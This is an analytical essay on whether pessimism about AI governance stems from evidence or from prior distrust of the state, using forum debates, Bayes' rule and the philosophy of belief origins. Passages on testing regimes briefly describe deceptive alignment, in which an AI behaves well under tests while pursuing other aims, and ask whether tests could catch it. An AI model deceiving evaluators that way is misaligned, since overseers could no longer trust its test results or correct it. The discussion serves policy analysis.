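# Whether AI governance pessimism reflects evidence or prior distrust of government

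## Who says AI pessimism is distrust of government, and what do they mean?

Governance pessimism is the expectation that governments and international bodies will not do enough to prevent a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. AI risk pessimists are people who assign a high probability to such a catastrophe. A person can hold either view without the other. For example, someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous may still expect governments to step in on time. Many well-known AI risk pessimists hold both views, but since 2023 some critics, several of them from the same circles, have argued that governance pessimism has little to do with AI and comes from a distrust of the state that its holders had before they thought about AI policy.

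Those circles are mostly two overlapping communities, rationalists and effective altruists. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a web forum for essays on reasoning and its errors that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Many rationalists live in the San Francisco Bay Area. Effective altruists try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and a large part of the movement has made AI risk a priority. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which spent years on the theory of controlling superhuman AI and now argues for an international halt to building it.

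### The assumption of an inattentive humanity

On 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, Matthew Barnett argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* that stories of AI catastrophe rest on a seldom-stated premise that society will either miss the danger until it is too late or do little about it. He called this the assumption of an inattentive humanity and thought events had refuted it.

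One of Barnett's examples was a scenario Marius Hobbhahn had published the year before. In it, an AI-designed virus kills about a thousand people and a medical AI hacks a large computing cluster, and the public forgets each episode as fast as it forgets an oil spill. Barnett agreed with Stefan Schubert, who had found this implausible. In their view, people understand oil spills and don't expect them to lead to anything worse, but would be much more frightened by harm from a poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year.

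Barnett found an older source for this pessimism in Yudkowsky's writing. In 2017, Yudkowsky argued that there would be no "fire alarm" for human-level AI, meaning no event that lets everyone know it is time to act and that acting won't look foolish. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had described a small team in a basement whose program improves itself until it overtakes the rest of the world. In that scenario, society would have almost nothing to regulate until the last weeks. Yudkowsky's expectation that society won't pay attention therefore need not be a judgement on officials, since even very good ones would miss the danger.

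Barnett countered all this with the events of 2023: the executive order, the UK's AI safety summit, a congressional hearing, an open letter calling for a pause in training larger models, and a statement by leading AI scientists that AI poses a risk of extinction. He stressed that these happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had barely affected the economy. He expected rules to become stricter and broader as the systems improved, and he gave numerical estimates for part of that forecast.

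Barnett also thought the timing pointed to impressive language models as the cause, rather than any special push by effective altruists. Some readers disagreed in comments on his post. Ulrik Horn suggested that policy was moving partly because effective altruists had funded and staffed the relevant institutes, and Siebe Rozendal added that their groundwork had made it easier for eminent scientists to speak up. This matters because Barnett's claim was about what society does by default. If governments took notice only because a determined group had campaigned for years, then 2023 is evidence that campaigning works, and we still don't know what governments would do without it. However, the European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, before talk of extinction reached mainstream politics. There was clearly some support for rules without the campaigners, though support for rules against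 ordinary harms is weaker evidence than Barnett needed.

### JWS blames libertarianism, and Barnett answers

The next morning a commenter called JWS agreed with Barnett and offered four reasons why the community had got this wrong. The one people remember is that the Bay Area rationalist scene is full of technology-loving libertarians who have a low opinion of the state on philosophical grounds and so think by default that "the government doesn't know what it's doing and won't do anything". JWS conceded in a footnote that this was an overly broad stereotype, and later added an edit apologising that the paragraph might come off as mean.

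JWS's other three reasons, which get less attention, are a habit of avoiding politics, which took its slogan from the essay "Politics is the Mind-Killer"; a belief in short timelines and a sudden takeoff, under which government action hardly matters; and a tendency to treat AI risk as purely technical. Lukas Finnveden objected that the essay is measured and only warns against using politics to learn or practise clear thinking. JWS replied that the claim about its influence came from social experience and intuition. At least in this exchange, the libertarian charge rests on roughly the same kind of evidence, an insider's impression that another commenter, Sharmake, shared.

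Barnett replied that he broadly shared the background biases JWS described, but that they had led him to the opposite forecast. His prior (what he expected before considering the specific evidence) was that governments regulate a frightening new technology by default. He doubted that the rules would be thoughtful or would weigh risks and benefits properly. To support this, he cited an old passage in which Yudkowsky, whom critics treat as the model governance pessimist, complained of the "many silent deaths of regulation". Yudkowsky had once worried, then, that society holds technology back too much. That worry is a reason to expect bad AI laws, but it is much less obvious why it would lead someone to expect none.

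JWS mostly came to agree with Barnett, calling his prior accurate and writing that the two did not disagree much. But JWS still complained that influential AI forecasting models, such as the "Bio Anchors" report from the funder Open Philanthropy, have no term for the possibility that society becomes alarmed and slows the technology down, and suspected that libertarian beliefs partly explained the omission. This inference seems weak. People who model the cost of computing may leave politics out because they do not know how to include it, and a model that omits politics does not predict that politicians will fail.

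### Three forecasts under one phrase

"Governments will fail" can mean at least three things, and JWS conflates two of them in the sentence about a government that is ignorant and inert.

Distrust of government can mean expecting governments not to act, as in the inattentive humanity of Barnett's post. An executive order or a summit can count against this forecast more directly than against the other kinds of distrust. Harrison Durland, replying to Barnett, agreed that the events of the preceding weeks should shift the views of people who had expected nothing useful from government, but he asked how often a burst of political talk ends in real action. He still feared that action would come late, be watered down or target lesser risks, and that the government would then move on to its next crisis.

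Pessimism can also mean expecting governments to act badly. Their rules might miss the danger, protect the companies they were meant to restrain, or do more harm than good. Barnett was himself a pessimist of this sort, up to a point. He worried more that politicians would rush through rules based on inaccurate models of the risk than that they would ignore AI. New legislation doesn't refute this kind of pessimism, because someone who expects bad laws may see a new law as confirmation.

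AI governance pessimism can also mean expecting governments to act reasonably and still fall short. This view depends on the difficulty threshold, the level of performance a government would have to reach to prevent catastrophe. If alignment (getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend) is hard enough, competent regulators with excellent advisers could do everything normally expected of them and still fail to prevent it. Barnett described this position and said he saw no strong evidence for it. Greg Colbourn replied that he saw no strong evidence against it, and was worried that a moratorium had not been under consideration at the UK summit. The two could agree completely about how governments work and still disagree as much as before, because their dispute is about how hard alignment is.

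A smaller dispute under the same post shows how easily these meanings are confused. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had been asked which policies he still did not expect. He named any testing regime robust to deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during tests while pursuing other aims. A commenter, SammyDMartin, pointed out that the UK's new AI Safety Institute already planned to test whether models deceive their operators, and considered this close to a refutation of the pessimists. The plan does refute anyone who thought no government would test for deception. But Habryka had specified a robust regime, and the announcement of a testing programme doesn't show whether its tests would catch a capable deceiver.

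### Libertarian and technocratic distrust

General distrust means expecting government to perform poorly on all subjects, even before considering AI. It takes two main forms in this debate.

Libertarian distrust of government starts from the incentives and limited knowledge of officials, and often adds a moral objection to state power. A clear example is *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), in which Maxwell Tabarrok argued that rules against the misuse of AI would turn out like rules for any other technology. Some would be reasonable, but many would be costly, because governments have an incentive to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense. Very little of that argument is specific to AI, and most of it could be applied to pharmaceuticals or housing.

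Technocratic distrust rests on the belief that politicians and officials lack expertise or ignore it. Barnett made a mild version of this argument using the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The US Congress passed the act to stop piracy, with strong support from both parties. But the act also made it illegal to break a digital lock even when no one was infringing any copyright, and some critics say this has discouraged cryptography research and left computer systems less secure. Barnett concluded that legislators easily go wrong when they do not fully understand a technology.

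If the best experts in the field drafted every bill and the legislature passed the drafts unchanged, most of the technocrat's worry would go away, but Tabarrok's would remain because organised groups would still exist and officials would still have reasons to please them. The libertarian also differs from the technocrat, doubting that any central body could gather the knowledge it would need, whereas the technocrat thinks the experts already have it and nobody in office is listening. The libertarian's remedy is therefore less government, while the technocrat's is government by better-informed people.

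### What else could explain the pessimism?

Pessimism about AI governance could also come from something other than general distrust of government. One possible source is an AI-specific argument, meaning a reason to expect government failure that depends on features of AI and would apply even to a government of ordinary or good competence. Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm is an example, as is a very high difficulty threshold. Someone persuaded by such an argument might still think the state handles food safety well. SammyDMartin raised another possibility, that people who already saw the danger watched governments do nothing and concluded that they were unable to act, when they just hadn't been persuaded.

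Mixtures are probably common. JWS's own list was one, since it included both a belief about sudden takeoff and the charge of libertarianism. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also combines the two kinds of reason. Replying to Tabarrok in April 2024, he said that people who want regulation against extinction know perfectly well how often regulation misfires, and want it because they think the unregulated worlds are worse. He had long thought the most likely outcome was regulatory capture, in which companies come to steer the rules that bind them. He did not expect a pause either, because he thought the corporations were too powerful. This is a familiar, general distrust, but it applies to companies as much as to the state, and his view of AI leads him to ask for state action anyway. In the same thread, Richard Ngo doubted that advocates of regulation had thought very hard about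 capture, and said he had seen little writing on how it might make the risk worse.

A commenter called Orpheus16 then imagined that the field had attracted national security officials instead of "Bay Area libertarians", and supposed that its members would have found it obvious that governments should decide what happens with AI. The remark was about who should make those decisions, and made no forecast. But it suggests a good way to frame the general-distrust explanation, which is to ask whether the field's forecast would change if the facts about AI were the same but the field had recruited different people.

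Some pessimism is about a particular government and fits none of these categories well. *Have we already lost?* (2026), an essay from inside the AI safety community, attributes its author's growing gloom partly to the current US administration, which had opposed or revoked many of the developments the author had counted as good signs. Losing hope because officials undid those steps is a response to events. The author is openly scornful of the administration, but scorn for one set of officials is not the same as a low opinion of government in general.

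### The same question for optimists

If a prior about the state can produce pessimism, it can produce optimism too. In an April 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (2020) on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett admitted a "personal bias" towards expecting society to regulate technologies too heavily. He found it hard to name one that was clearly underregulated. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, named synthetic biology and gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible, more harmful or harder to counter), and Barnett asked him why. Barnett's confidence that AI would meet a strong response came partly from a general view of how societies treat technology, which makes it the same sort of belief JWS had attributed to the other side.

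People who would leave AI to the market face a similar objection. A commenter called cousin_it asked Tabarrok why, if governments cannot see past their borders and terms of office, anyone should entrust human survival to firms that care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that firms handle the future better than politicians do, because the price of an asset reflects what it will yield later. A farmer about to retire does not exhaust the soil, since that would lower the price of the farm. This argument works for farms, but it depends on a future buyer who would bear the loss, and there would be none after human extinction. *Before Leviathan Wakes*, another essay on AI policy, openly bases its position on a broader political outlook. The writer, a classical liberal by intellect and a conservative by temperament, is sceptical of top-down projects to remake the world and therefore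 opposes "literally almost all AI regulation".

Some critics make the reverse accusation, that AI risk pessimists trust governments too much. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* mocks them for imagining that a slower pace would bring more care and wiser decisions, and says that almost none of them can name a mechanism. This criticism applies to campaigners who expect a pause to make officials wiser, but not to those who only want the delay, because a badly designed law can slow an industry about as effectively as a good one.

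## When is a general view of government a fair starting point?

Most people's priors about government come from earlier evidence, so pessimism about AI governance can reflect both a prior and evidence. Someone who has watched a city fail to build housing for ten years, for example, will come to AI policy with a low opinion of officials, and that prior is a conclusion they drew from the city's record on housing.

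Someone who knows only that a new agency belongs to the government can hardly do better than to start by asking how such agencies usually perform. But it is difficult to choose which past cases to use. Tabarrok looked at regulation in general and expected costly rules, while Barnett looked at how societies treat new technologies and expected many rules. Probability theory doesn't settle which set of cases AI belongs to. A general view of government becomes a poor guide when someone keeps relying on it after learning more specific facts, such as how governments have handled similar dangers or what they have already done about AI.

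### Two people, one event

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest in odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, because someone who holds it expects the claim to be true once for every nine times it is false. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds that a claim is true after taking the evidence into account. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

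Suppose two people are estimating the probability that governments will act adequately to prevent an AI catastrophe. One starts at 10% and the other at 50%. A large country then passes a law requiring independent tests of the most capable models. Both people think such a law is three times as likely if governments will act adequately as if they won't. The first person's odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%, and the second person's rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%.

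Both have updated correctly, even though the gap between them grew from 40 percentage points before the law to 50 after it. The second person's odds were nine times the first person's before the law and are still nine times as high. Their remaining disagreement therefore doesn't show that either of them is biased or ignored the evidence.

More evidence would eventually bring their estimates together. A second independent event of the same strength would move them to 50% and 90%, and a third to 75% and 96%. But this works only if they agree on how strong the evidence from each event is, and people in AI policy often disagree about that. When Ulrik Horn suggested that effective altruists had brought about some of the policy activity of 2023, he was in effect arguing for a likelihood ratio closer to 1.

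A low opinion of government can also affect someone's likelihood ratio, where it doesn't automatically belong. Suppose the first person dismisses the testing law because governments usually fail. She has already used that reason to arrive at 10%. The likelihood ratio depends on how often governments that go on to fail pass laws like this one, compared with governments that go on to succeed. If both kinds pass them equally often, perhaps because passing a law looks good, the ratio is 1 and the law should not change anyone's estimate. She can argue for that, but she would have to compare testing laws that came to nothing with testing laws that worked, because knowing that failure is common isn't enough to establish it.

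### Counting the same evidence twice

Counting the same evidence twice is an error whatever view of government a person starts with, and it is the error of this kind most likely to affect this debate. Suppose, for illustration, that at the start of 2020 a person thought there was a 50% chance that governments would act adequately on AI. She then watched them handle COVID and thought what she saw was three times as probable if they would fail on AI as it was if they would not. That is a likelihood ratio of 1/3 for adequate action, so her odds fell from 1:1 to 1:3, which is a probability of 25%.

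Three years later, someone asks her about AI policy. She remembers that she doesn't expect much from governments, which is her 25% estimate. When asked for a reason, she thinks of COVID and finds it persuasive again. If she multiplies her odds by 1/3 a second time, she gets 1 to 9, or 10%, with no new evidence to justify the drop from 25%.

Few people do this arithmetic explicitly, so the error is hard to catch. It can occur whenever someone cites a general distrust of the state and a list of government failures as two separate reasons for pessimism. They are separate only to the extent that the distrust came from something other than the listed failures.

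Counting friends' opinions separately can multiply the error. Suppose our pessimist, still at 50%, had paid no attention to the pandemic herself but had three friends who became gloomy about governments because of it. If she treats each friend's gloom as separate evidence with a ratio of 1/3, her estimate falls below 4%. If the pandemic is their only evidence, her estimate should fall only to about 25%.

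Optimists can also count the same evidence twice. Someone might believe, mainly because of what happened to nuclear power, that societies restrict new technologies, and then cite nuclear power as a further reason to expect strict rules for AI. If the nuclear case has a likelihood ratio of 3, counting it once raises her confidence from 50% to 75%, and counting it again raises it to 90% without any new information.

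A related problem arises when events share a cause. Barnett listed five events from 2023, including the US executive order and the UK summit. If the events were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 3, together they would raise even a 10% probability to 96%. But Barnett himself thought that impressive language models explained the timing. Once we know that the models had alarmed politicians, a hearing, a summit and an order within a few months of each other aren't very surprising, whether or not the alarm will lead to anything adequate. The later events should therefore have ratios much closer to 1. Barnett didn't multiply ratios this way, but a reader impressed by the length of the list may be doing something similar.

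### Does it matter where a belief came from?

JWS's complaint about Bay Area libertarians concerned the origin of a belief. Rejecting a claim merely because of how someone came to believe it is the genetic fallacy. A belief formed for bad reasons can still be true, and governments may well fail on AI even if everyone who expects it picked up the idea from friends.

Still, the origin of a belief is sometimes relevant to whether a person should keep it. *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) begins with a harmless case in which White believes his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is named Owen. The memory both causes and justifies the belief. Telling someone "you just believe that because" is therefore a criticism only when the cause of the belief is not also a good reason for it.

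In *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), the philosopher Katia Vavova tries to work out when that criticism should make a person less confident. She defines an irrelevant influence as something that affected a person's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Her main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between sentences that are true by meaning alone and sentences that are true because of how the world is. Those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

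One response, which Vavova attributes to Ronald Dworkin, is that Cohen can look at his arguments, see that they are good, and count himself lucky. She thinks the same reasoning would also justify keeping beliefs that should be doubted. For example, a person who learns that a hypnotist made him believe Portland is the capital of Maine should start to doubt it, even though facts about hypnotists have no bearing on which city is the capital.

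Vavova uses an imagined experiment to find out what makes the difference. A volunteer watches a short video, reads some data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients, and becomes convinced that the therapy works. An email then tells her that for half the volunteers, the video contained hidden cues that led them to find the data compelling. The experimenters won't reveal which half she was in. She can't reassure herself by remembering how convincing the data looked, since it would have looked just as convincing if she had been primed. The experimenter, like anyone, might also have been primed at some point, but has no evidence of it and can carry on as before. So the mere possibility of a bad influence doesn't require a change of mind.

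Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are wrong, irrational or overconfident about it. An independent reason can't rest on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. She rejects a stricter rule that would require people to revise whenever they lacked independent reason to think they were reliable. White had already objected that such demands lead to doubt about nearly everything.

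### "Because your friends are libertarians"

A person might be told that she expects governments to fail because her friends are libertarians. That accusation contains several claims, and most of them must be true for it to hold.

First, her friends have to be libertarians, which a survey could check.

The critic also has to show that her friends caused her expectation. Someone who already distrusted the state may have been drawn to the rationalist community partly for that reason. Even if her friends did influence her, the critic has to show that she would have expected something else in different company. Orpheus16 raised this question by imagining a field full of national security officials.

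The influence must also be irrelevant in Vavova's sense. If her friends told her how agencies behave and gave her examples she could check, their influence was rather like White's memory of the name Owen, in that it gave her a reason for her belief as well as causing it. She has no such defence if she only picked up a tone of contempt.

Next, she needs good independent reason to think that the influence has led her astray. The accusation usually has the least support on this point. A critic can't supply the reason by insisting that governments will handle AI well, because that is what they disagree about. If people like her friends had been too gloomy about governments in a run of forecasts on other subjects, that would be much better evidence.

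Finally, the pessimist has to work out what to change. Vavova points out that people generally can't correct for an influence without knowing how it affected them. Some of the pessimist's reasons may also have little to do with her friends' politics. If half of her pessimism comes from a belief that the difficulty threshold is very high, discovering that she has absorbed a libertarian view of officials should affect only the other half.

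Friends affect which reasons a person hears, so a critic has a good reply to the pessimist who says that her friends gave her reasons. If all the stories that reach her are about drugs approved too late and reactors never built, each story may be true, but the collection will still mislead her about how often governments fail. She has a separate reason to worry if she grants that some other group, perhaps European civil servants, is as intelligent and well informed as her friends and expects governments to do much better. She is then in the same position as Cohen, who thought Harvard was just as good a school as Oxford. On Vavova's account, he therefore couldn't stay confident by deciding that Oxford must have been better because it had led him to the truth.

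The pessimist can respond by finding an independent reason to think that the other group has the distorted view. Vavova imagines such a reason for Cohen. If W. V. Quine at Harvard had been enormously charismatic and A. J. Ayer at Oxford a bore, Harvard's students would have been more likely to be swayed by a teacher's charm, and Cohen could have kept his belief. The pessimist might likewise point out that civil servants have a career interest in believing that government works. This is a reasonable point, but she may not be entitled to it. If her pessimism already rests on the claim that officials believe whatever suits them, that claim is part of what the critic is questioning, so it isn't independent.

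White argued that discoveries like Cohen's are worrying only because they point to disagreement with other intelligent people. If he is right, the pessimist can ignore her friends' politics and ask only how many well-informed people disagree with her and how good their judgement is. Vavova replies that evidence of disagreement and evidence about where a belief came from often suggest different errors. When two people get different answers to a sum, one of them has probably just made a slip, whereas an upbringing or a social circle can produce a systematic error. I think Vavova's view fits the present debate better, because if the pessimist's circle shared a bias, she couldn't correct it by polling more of her friends.

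Many people will be somewhere in the middle. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses "gray cases", in which learning what caused a belief is worrying but does not justify giving it up. A pessimist in this position could look for cases her friends would have been unlikely to mention, such as dangers that governments handled quietly and well.

The same questions apply to a person who expects governments to cope because she works for one or grew up in a well-run country. Barnett admitted to a bias towards expecting too much regulation. This is more useful than a general admission of bias because readers who take it seriously know to lower his forecasts of regulation a little.

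### Why bias and an honest low prior look alike

Critics often suspect that pessimists distort new evidence to suit their politics, which would be worse than having a bad starting point. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* defines as an unconscious tendency to fit one's assessment of facts to a goal other than finding the truth. The essay distinguishes it from confirmation bias, in which a person's existing beliefs about the facts determine how much weight she gives to new evidence.

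It is hard to tell from the outside whether anyone is doing this. Republicans are much less likely than Democrats to believe that human activity is a primary cause of climate change, and the usual explanation is that people reject information that conflicts with their existing views. Druckman and McGrath (2018) argue in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* that researchers have trouble identifying motivated reasoning in such data, because people who sincerely want to be accurate will also diverge if they start with different beliefs or trust different sources. This doesn't imply that motivated reasoning is rare.

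Under Bayes' rule, someone who starts at 2% and gives an encouraging event its full likelihood ratio of 3 ends up just below 6%. She seems to have barely moved compared with someone who went from 50% to 75%, although both applied the same ratio. People's final estimates alone are even less informative than the size of the change. A person who is now at 25% may have started at 10% and treated the event as good news, or started at 50% and treated the same event as bad news.

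Experiments don't automatically solve this. In one common design, researchers show people studies that are identical except for their opposite conclusions, and see whether they give a higher rating to the one whose conclusion they like. In another, they attribute the same information to a friendly or an unfriendly party. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argued that both designs often change other things along with the political motive. Suppose libertarians read two versions of an evaluation of an AI testing agency, and think less of the version in which the agency succeeds. They may dislike the conclusion, but it may also conflict with what they already believed about agencies, and people are generally more critical of surprising results, even when the results have nothing to do with politics.

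To separate bias from an unusual prior, one needs to know what a person believed before the evidence, how informative the evidence was, and what she believed afterwards. *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), by the same three researchers, measured all three. In the first of its two studies, 501 American adults gave the probability that each of 16 political statements was true. Half the statements favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans. After each answer, participants saw the word "true" or "false". They knew this signal was correct two times in three, which gave it a likelihood ratio of 2. Later they judged every statement again. Someone who started at 40% and saw "true" should have finished at about 57%. A biased participant would move too far after welcome signals or not far enough after unwelcome ones.

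The researchers tested a popular theory that clever people are especially good at defending their side. Across both studies, they found little evidence that analytic thinkers were more politically biased in this sense, and consistent evidence that their answers were closer to those Bayes' rule requires. This gives some reason to doubt that AI pessimists must be especially good at rationalising because they are clever. But it is limited evidence about AI policy, because the likelihood ratio of an executive order is unknown. Asking people to estimate the ratio themselves only partly solves this, since a biased person can give a biased estimate and then update from it perfectly.

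What people say about evidence can also be a poor guide to how it affects them. Tappin and colleagues recall a 1987 experiment in which Ziva Kunda showed people research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee were the most critical of the research but still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. A pessimist who scorns a new AI law in a forum may likewise have become more hopeful because of it. The setting may matter too. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* describes experiments testing whether partisan goals cause resistance to evidence, and its title summarises the answer. An argument in which one side has just called the other a bunch of libertarians is probably a poor place to measure anyone's openness to evidence.

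People can also check their own reasoning before an event. Bayes' rule implies that a person's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities she would hold after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. Suppose she puts the chance that AI will be governed well at 40%, and thinks a bill on AI testing has an even chance of passing. If its passage would raise her to 50%, its defeat must lower her to 30%. A pessimist who would take passage as proof that companies control the regulator, and defeat as proof that the legislature is paralysed, would become gloomier whatever happened. Either she should have been gloomier already, or she is fitting the events to her view. An optimist breaks the same rule if she would treat passage as the response she predicted, and defeat as a sign only that the danger isn't obvious enough yet. Either of them could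 check for this mistake by writing down, before the vote, the probability she would hold after each result.

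## Which reasons for expecting failure are specific to AI?

If the pessimist with libertarian friends takes her critics seriously, she will discount her friends' stories and raise her opinion of officials to whatever the wider record supports. She may still expect governments to fail on AI for reasons specific to AI. We can identify these reasons by asking whether the same trouble would face a highly competent government, one that hires able people, listens to them, passes sensible laws in time and enforces them.

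### A task harder than any government has managed

In 2023 two critics made nearly opposite complaints about the case for AI catastrophe. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major funder of AI safety work, thought MIRI's argument was almost more about sociology than computer science. It seemed to depend on people reacting too late, refusing to give up rewards and living under a feckless government. Stefan Schubert noticed that of Rob Bensinger's ten reasons for expecting catastrophe, nine were about AI and only one was about how society would respond.

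Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI but gives his own views in his posts, answered both of them in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* (2023). AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. Besides alignment, Bensinger worried about the deployment problem, which is how to stop anyone in the world from releasing a dangerous system once the technology exists. He thought his case needed strong claims about how hard these two problems are, but only weak claims about society.

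One of his more modest claims is that if fifty large AI companies could use a dangerous AGI, at least one would. It doesn't take much cynicism to accept this. Even if each company had a 95% chance of holding back, and they all decided independently, the chance that all fifty would hold back would be under 8%.

The argument from difficulty has three premises. Preventing a catastrophe requires solving both problems, which means getting many things right, including some very unlike what governments normally do. No government has ever performed at that level. And governments rarely do much better than any government has done before. Bensinger calls the conclusion an "anti-prediction" because it rules out a small and demanding set of outcomes without specifying what governments will do instead. When Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky how he expected governments to respond to AI, Yudkowsky also declined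 to give a specific forecast. He said he was sceptical of political events going better than any political event ever has, and agreed that this covered deep US-China cooperation before AI had caused any disasters.

MIRI's 2024 strategy update describes Yudkowsky's minimum for government action as an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs (the computations that produce new models), under an international agreement with real enforcement. In 2021 Ngo had suggested measuring the required effort against past national efforts, such as the Apollo programme and the two world wars. Yudkowsky answered that an effort on the scale of the Second World War would start to gain significant time, but that the world would end before anyone came close to it. He later softened his view somewhat after Carl Shulman pointed out that advanced chips come from a single supply chain, which depends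 on one maker of lithography machines, the Dutch company ASML. Yudkowsky allowed that governments could perhaps control AI chips with only First World War levels of cooperation.

Most critics dispute how difficult alignment is. Barnett wrote in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that alignment "will probably be somewhat easy", and considered existing language models such as GPT-4 the most direct evidence. A commenter on MIRI's update thought the problem might be hard but still solvable within ten years, because perhaps only ten to twenty people had tried original approaches, and many of them shared the same background assumptions. The commenter compared this to physicists in the late 1800s, who spent decades looking for the ether before special relativity arrived quite suddenly. Bensinger agreed that no amount of failed work can rule out a brilliant new idea, but he had seen enough obstacles and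 failed attempts to bet strongly against one.

Good behaviour from GPT-4 supports Barnett's view, but it is weaker evidence about systems that could do irreversible damage if their training had gone wrong. This limit came up in the comments on Bensinger's post, where one reader claimed that training a model on human ratings of its answers guarantees that it won't develop aims of its own. Another replied that such training works by trial and error, and that with a superhuman system the first error could kill everybody.

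A critic could also accept that alignment is hard and say that governments need only ban the technology until someone solves it. Bensinger thought a panic might delay the technology by five years or, amazingly, even twenty. But he expected superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to end in catastrophe even if it came in 2055 rather than 2035, because someone would still have to solve the same problems. This makes the threshold very high, because governments would have to stop AI and also make sure that somebody used the time well.

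Schubert objected that nobody should be very confident AI will cause a catastrophe, because that depends on how society responds, and nobody knows how it will. Bensinger acknowledged the tension and said that uncertainty about society was one of the largest reasons he had any hope. But he argued that a person can be unsure how a government will behave and still be fairly sure it won't do something extraordinarily difficult.

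Even a highly competent government would fail if governing AI required more than competence can achieve. Yudkowsky's comparison with the Second World War doesn't quite establish that it does, because governments did mobilise on that scale in the 1940s. His prediction that they won't come close to it for AI is about their willingness, and someone with a higher opinion of governments could reasonably disagree. His claim that even this much effort would only start to buy time is more specific to AI.

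### An illustrative model of the threshold

Suppose one could score how well governments handle hard problems on a single scale, and that the scores followed a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Most scores would be near the mean, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, would measure how far they spread around it. If a government needs a score of at least T to prevent a catastrophe, then

probability of success = 1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

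where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The numbers below are purely illustrative and don't come from data on real governments. Two observers agree that σ is 1, but the distrustful one puts the mean at 0 and the trusting one puts it at 1.

| Threshold (T) | Distrustful observer (μ = 0) | Trusting observer (μ = 1) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% | 34 |
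| 1 | 16% | 50% | 34 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 16% | 14 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 2 |

Trust in government makes the largest difference, in percentage points, when the problem is moderately difficult. The gap peaks at 38 points when the threshold is halfway between the two means. If the problem is very easy, with a threshold two standard deviations below the distrustful observer's mean, she already gives governments a 98% chance, so more trust can hardly raise it. At a threshold of 3, both observers expect failure, even though they disagree about government as much as in every other row.

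The ratio between their estimates, however, grows as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 0, the trusting observer thinks success is less than twice as likely as the distrustful one does, but at a threshold of 3, she thinks it is about 17 times as likely. Someone who believes the odds are terrible can therefore care a great deal about improving governments, even though the improvement would barely change her forecast. MIRI took a similar position when it called its policy efforts very unlikely to save us but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work.

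Few people know the threshold exactly. An observer who thinks it is equally likely to be 0 or 3 should average the two rows, which gives 25% for the distrustful observer and 43% for the trusting one, a gap of 18 points. So only someone quite confident that alignment is very hard or very easy can dismiss the quality of government as a side issue.

The chance of success also depends on the spread of scores. If σ were 2 instead of 1, the distrustful observer's chance of success at a threshold of 3 would rise from 0.13% to 6.7%. One reason to expect a wide spread is that governments can be good at one thing and bad at another that is objectively easier. A LessWrong commenter raised this point in a discussion of pandemic policy and thought it might justify about a 10% hope of sane behaviour on AI. The model also assumes a normal distribution, which makes extreme performances very rare, and the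 real distribution may not. Using the model to justify near-certainty of failure requires defending that assumption as well as the threshold.

### The contrast with nuclear weapons

Governments have kept nuclear weapons out of most countries' hands, but Yudkowsky has argued that this precedent depended on physical facts about the weapons. Not every country can mine uranium, enrichment centrifuges were hard to build outside well-developed countries, and the few great powers that had the bomb did not want others to get it. He said that a bomb more like AI would produce gold, and more gold the higher its owner turned it up, until at some unpredictable setting it set fire to the atmosphere.

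The argument assumes that more capable AI earns its developers more money, that AI becomes catastrophic beyond some level of capability, and that nobody can tell in advance what that level is. Yudkowsky added that control of hardware may not last, because AI is partly software and better methods can let people build the same system with much less hardware.

The owners of an AI company would die in the catastrophe too, but their interest in surviving only helps if they know where to stop. If they believe the danger is still far away, they will see more profit in the next model and little risk. If they think it is close, they may expect a rival to continue anyway, in which case stopping would cost them money without saving anyone.

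A regulator could perhaps identify the dangerous level by testing every new model for dangerous abilities, and block the release of those that fail. This would help a great deal if the tests were reliable, which is why Habryka asked for a testing regime that a deceptive AI couldn't fool. A reader of Barnett's post on the social response to AI doubted that the tools for this existed, and thought that without more progress on understanding how AI systems work internally, even the easy cases of deception would require onerous tests.

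The premise about hardware is easier to challenge, since Shulman's point about the chip supply chain suggests that governments could control chips somewhat as they control uranium. How long that control would last depends on how much more efficient the software can become. One commenter on Barnett's post put the chance that hobbyists or a small team would build AGI at roughly 15%, because physics seems to permit vastly more efficient algorithms than anyone has found. Even on that estimate, controlling large computing clusters would probably cover the first dangerous systems, though perhaps not later ones.

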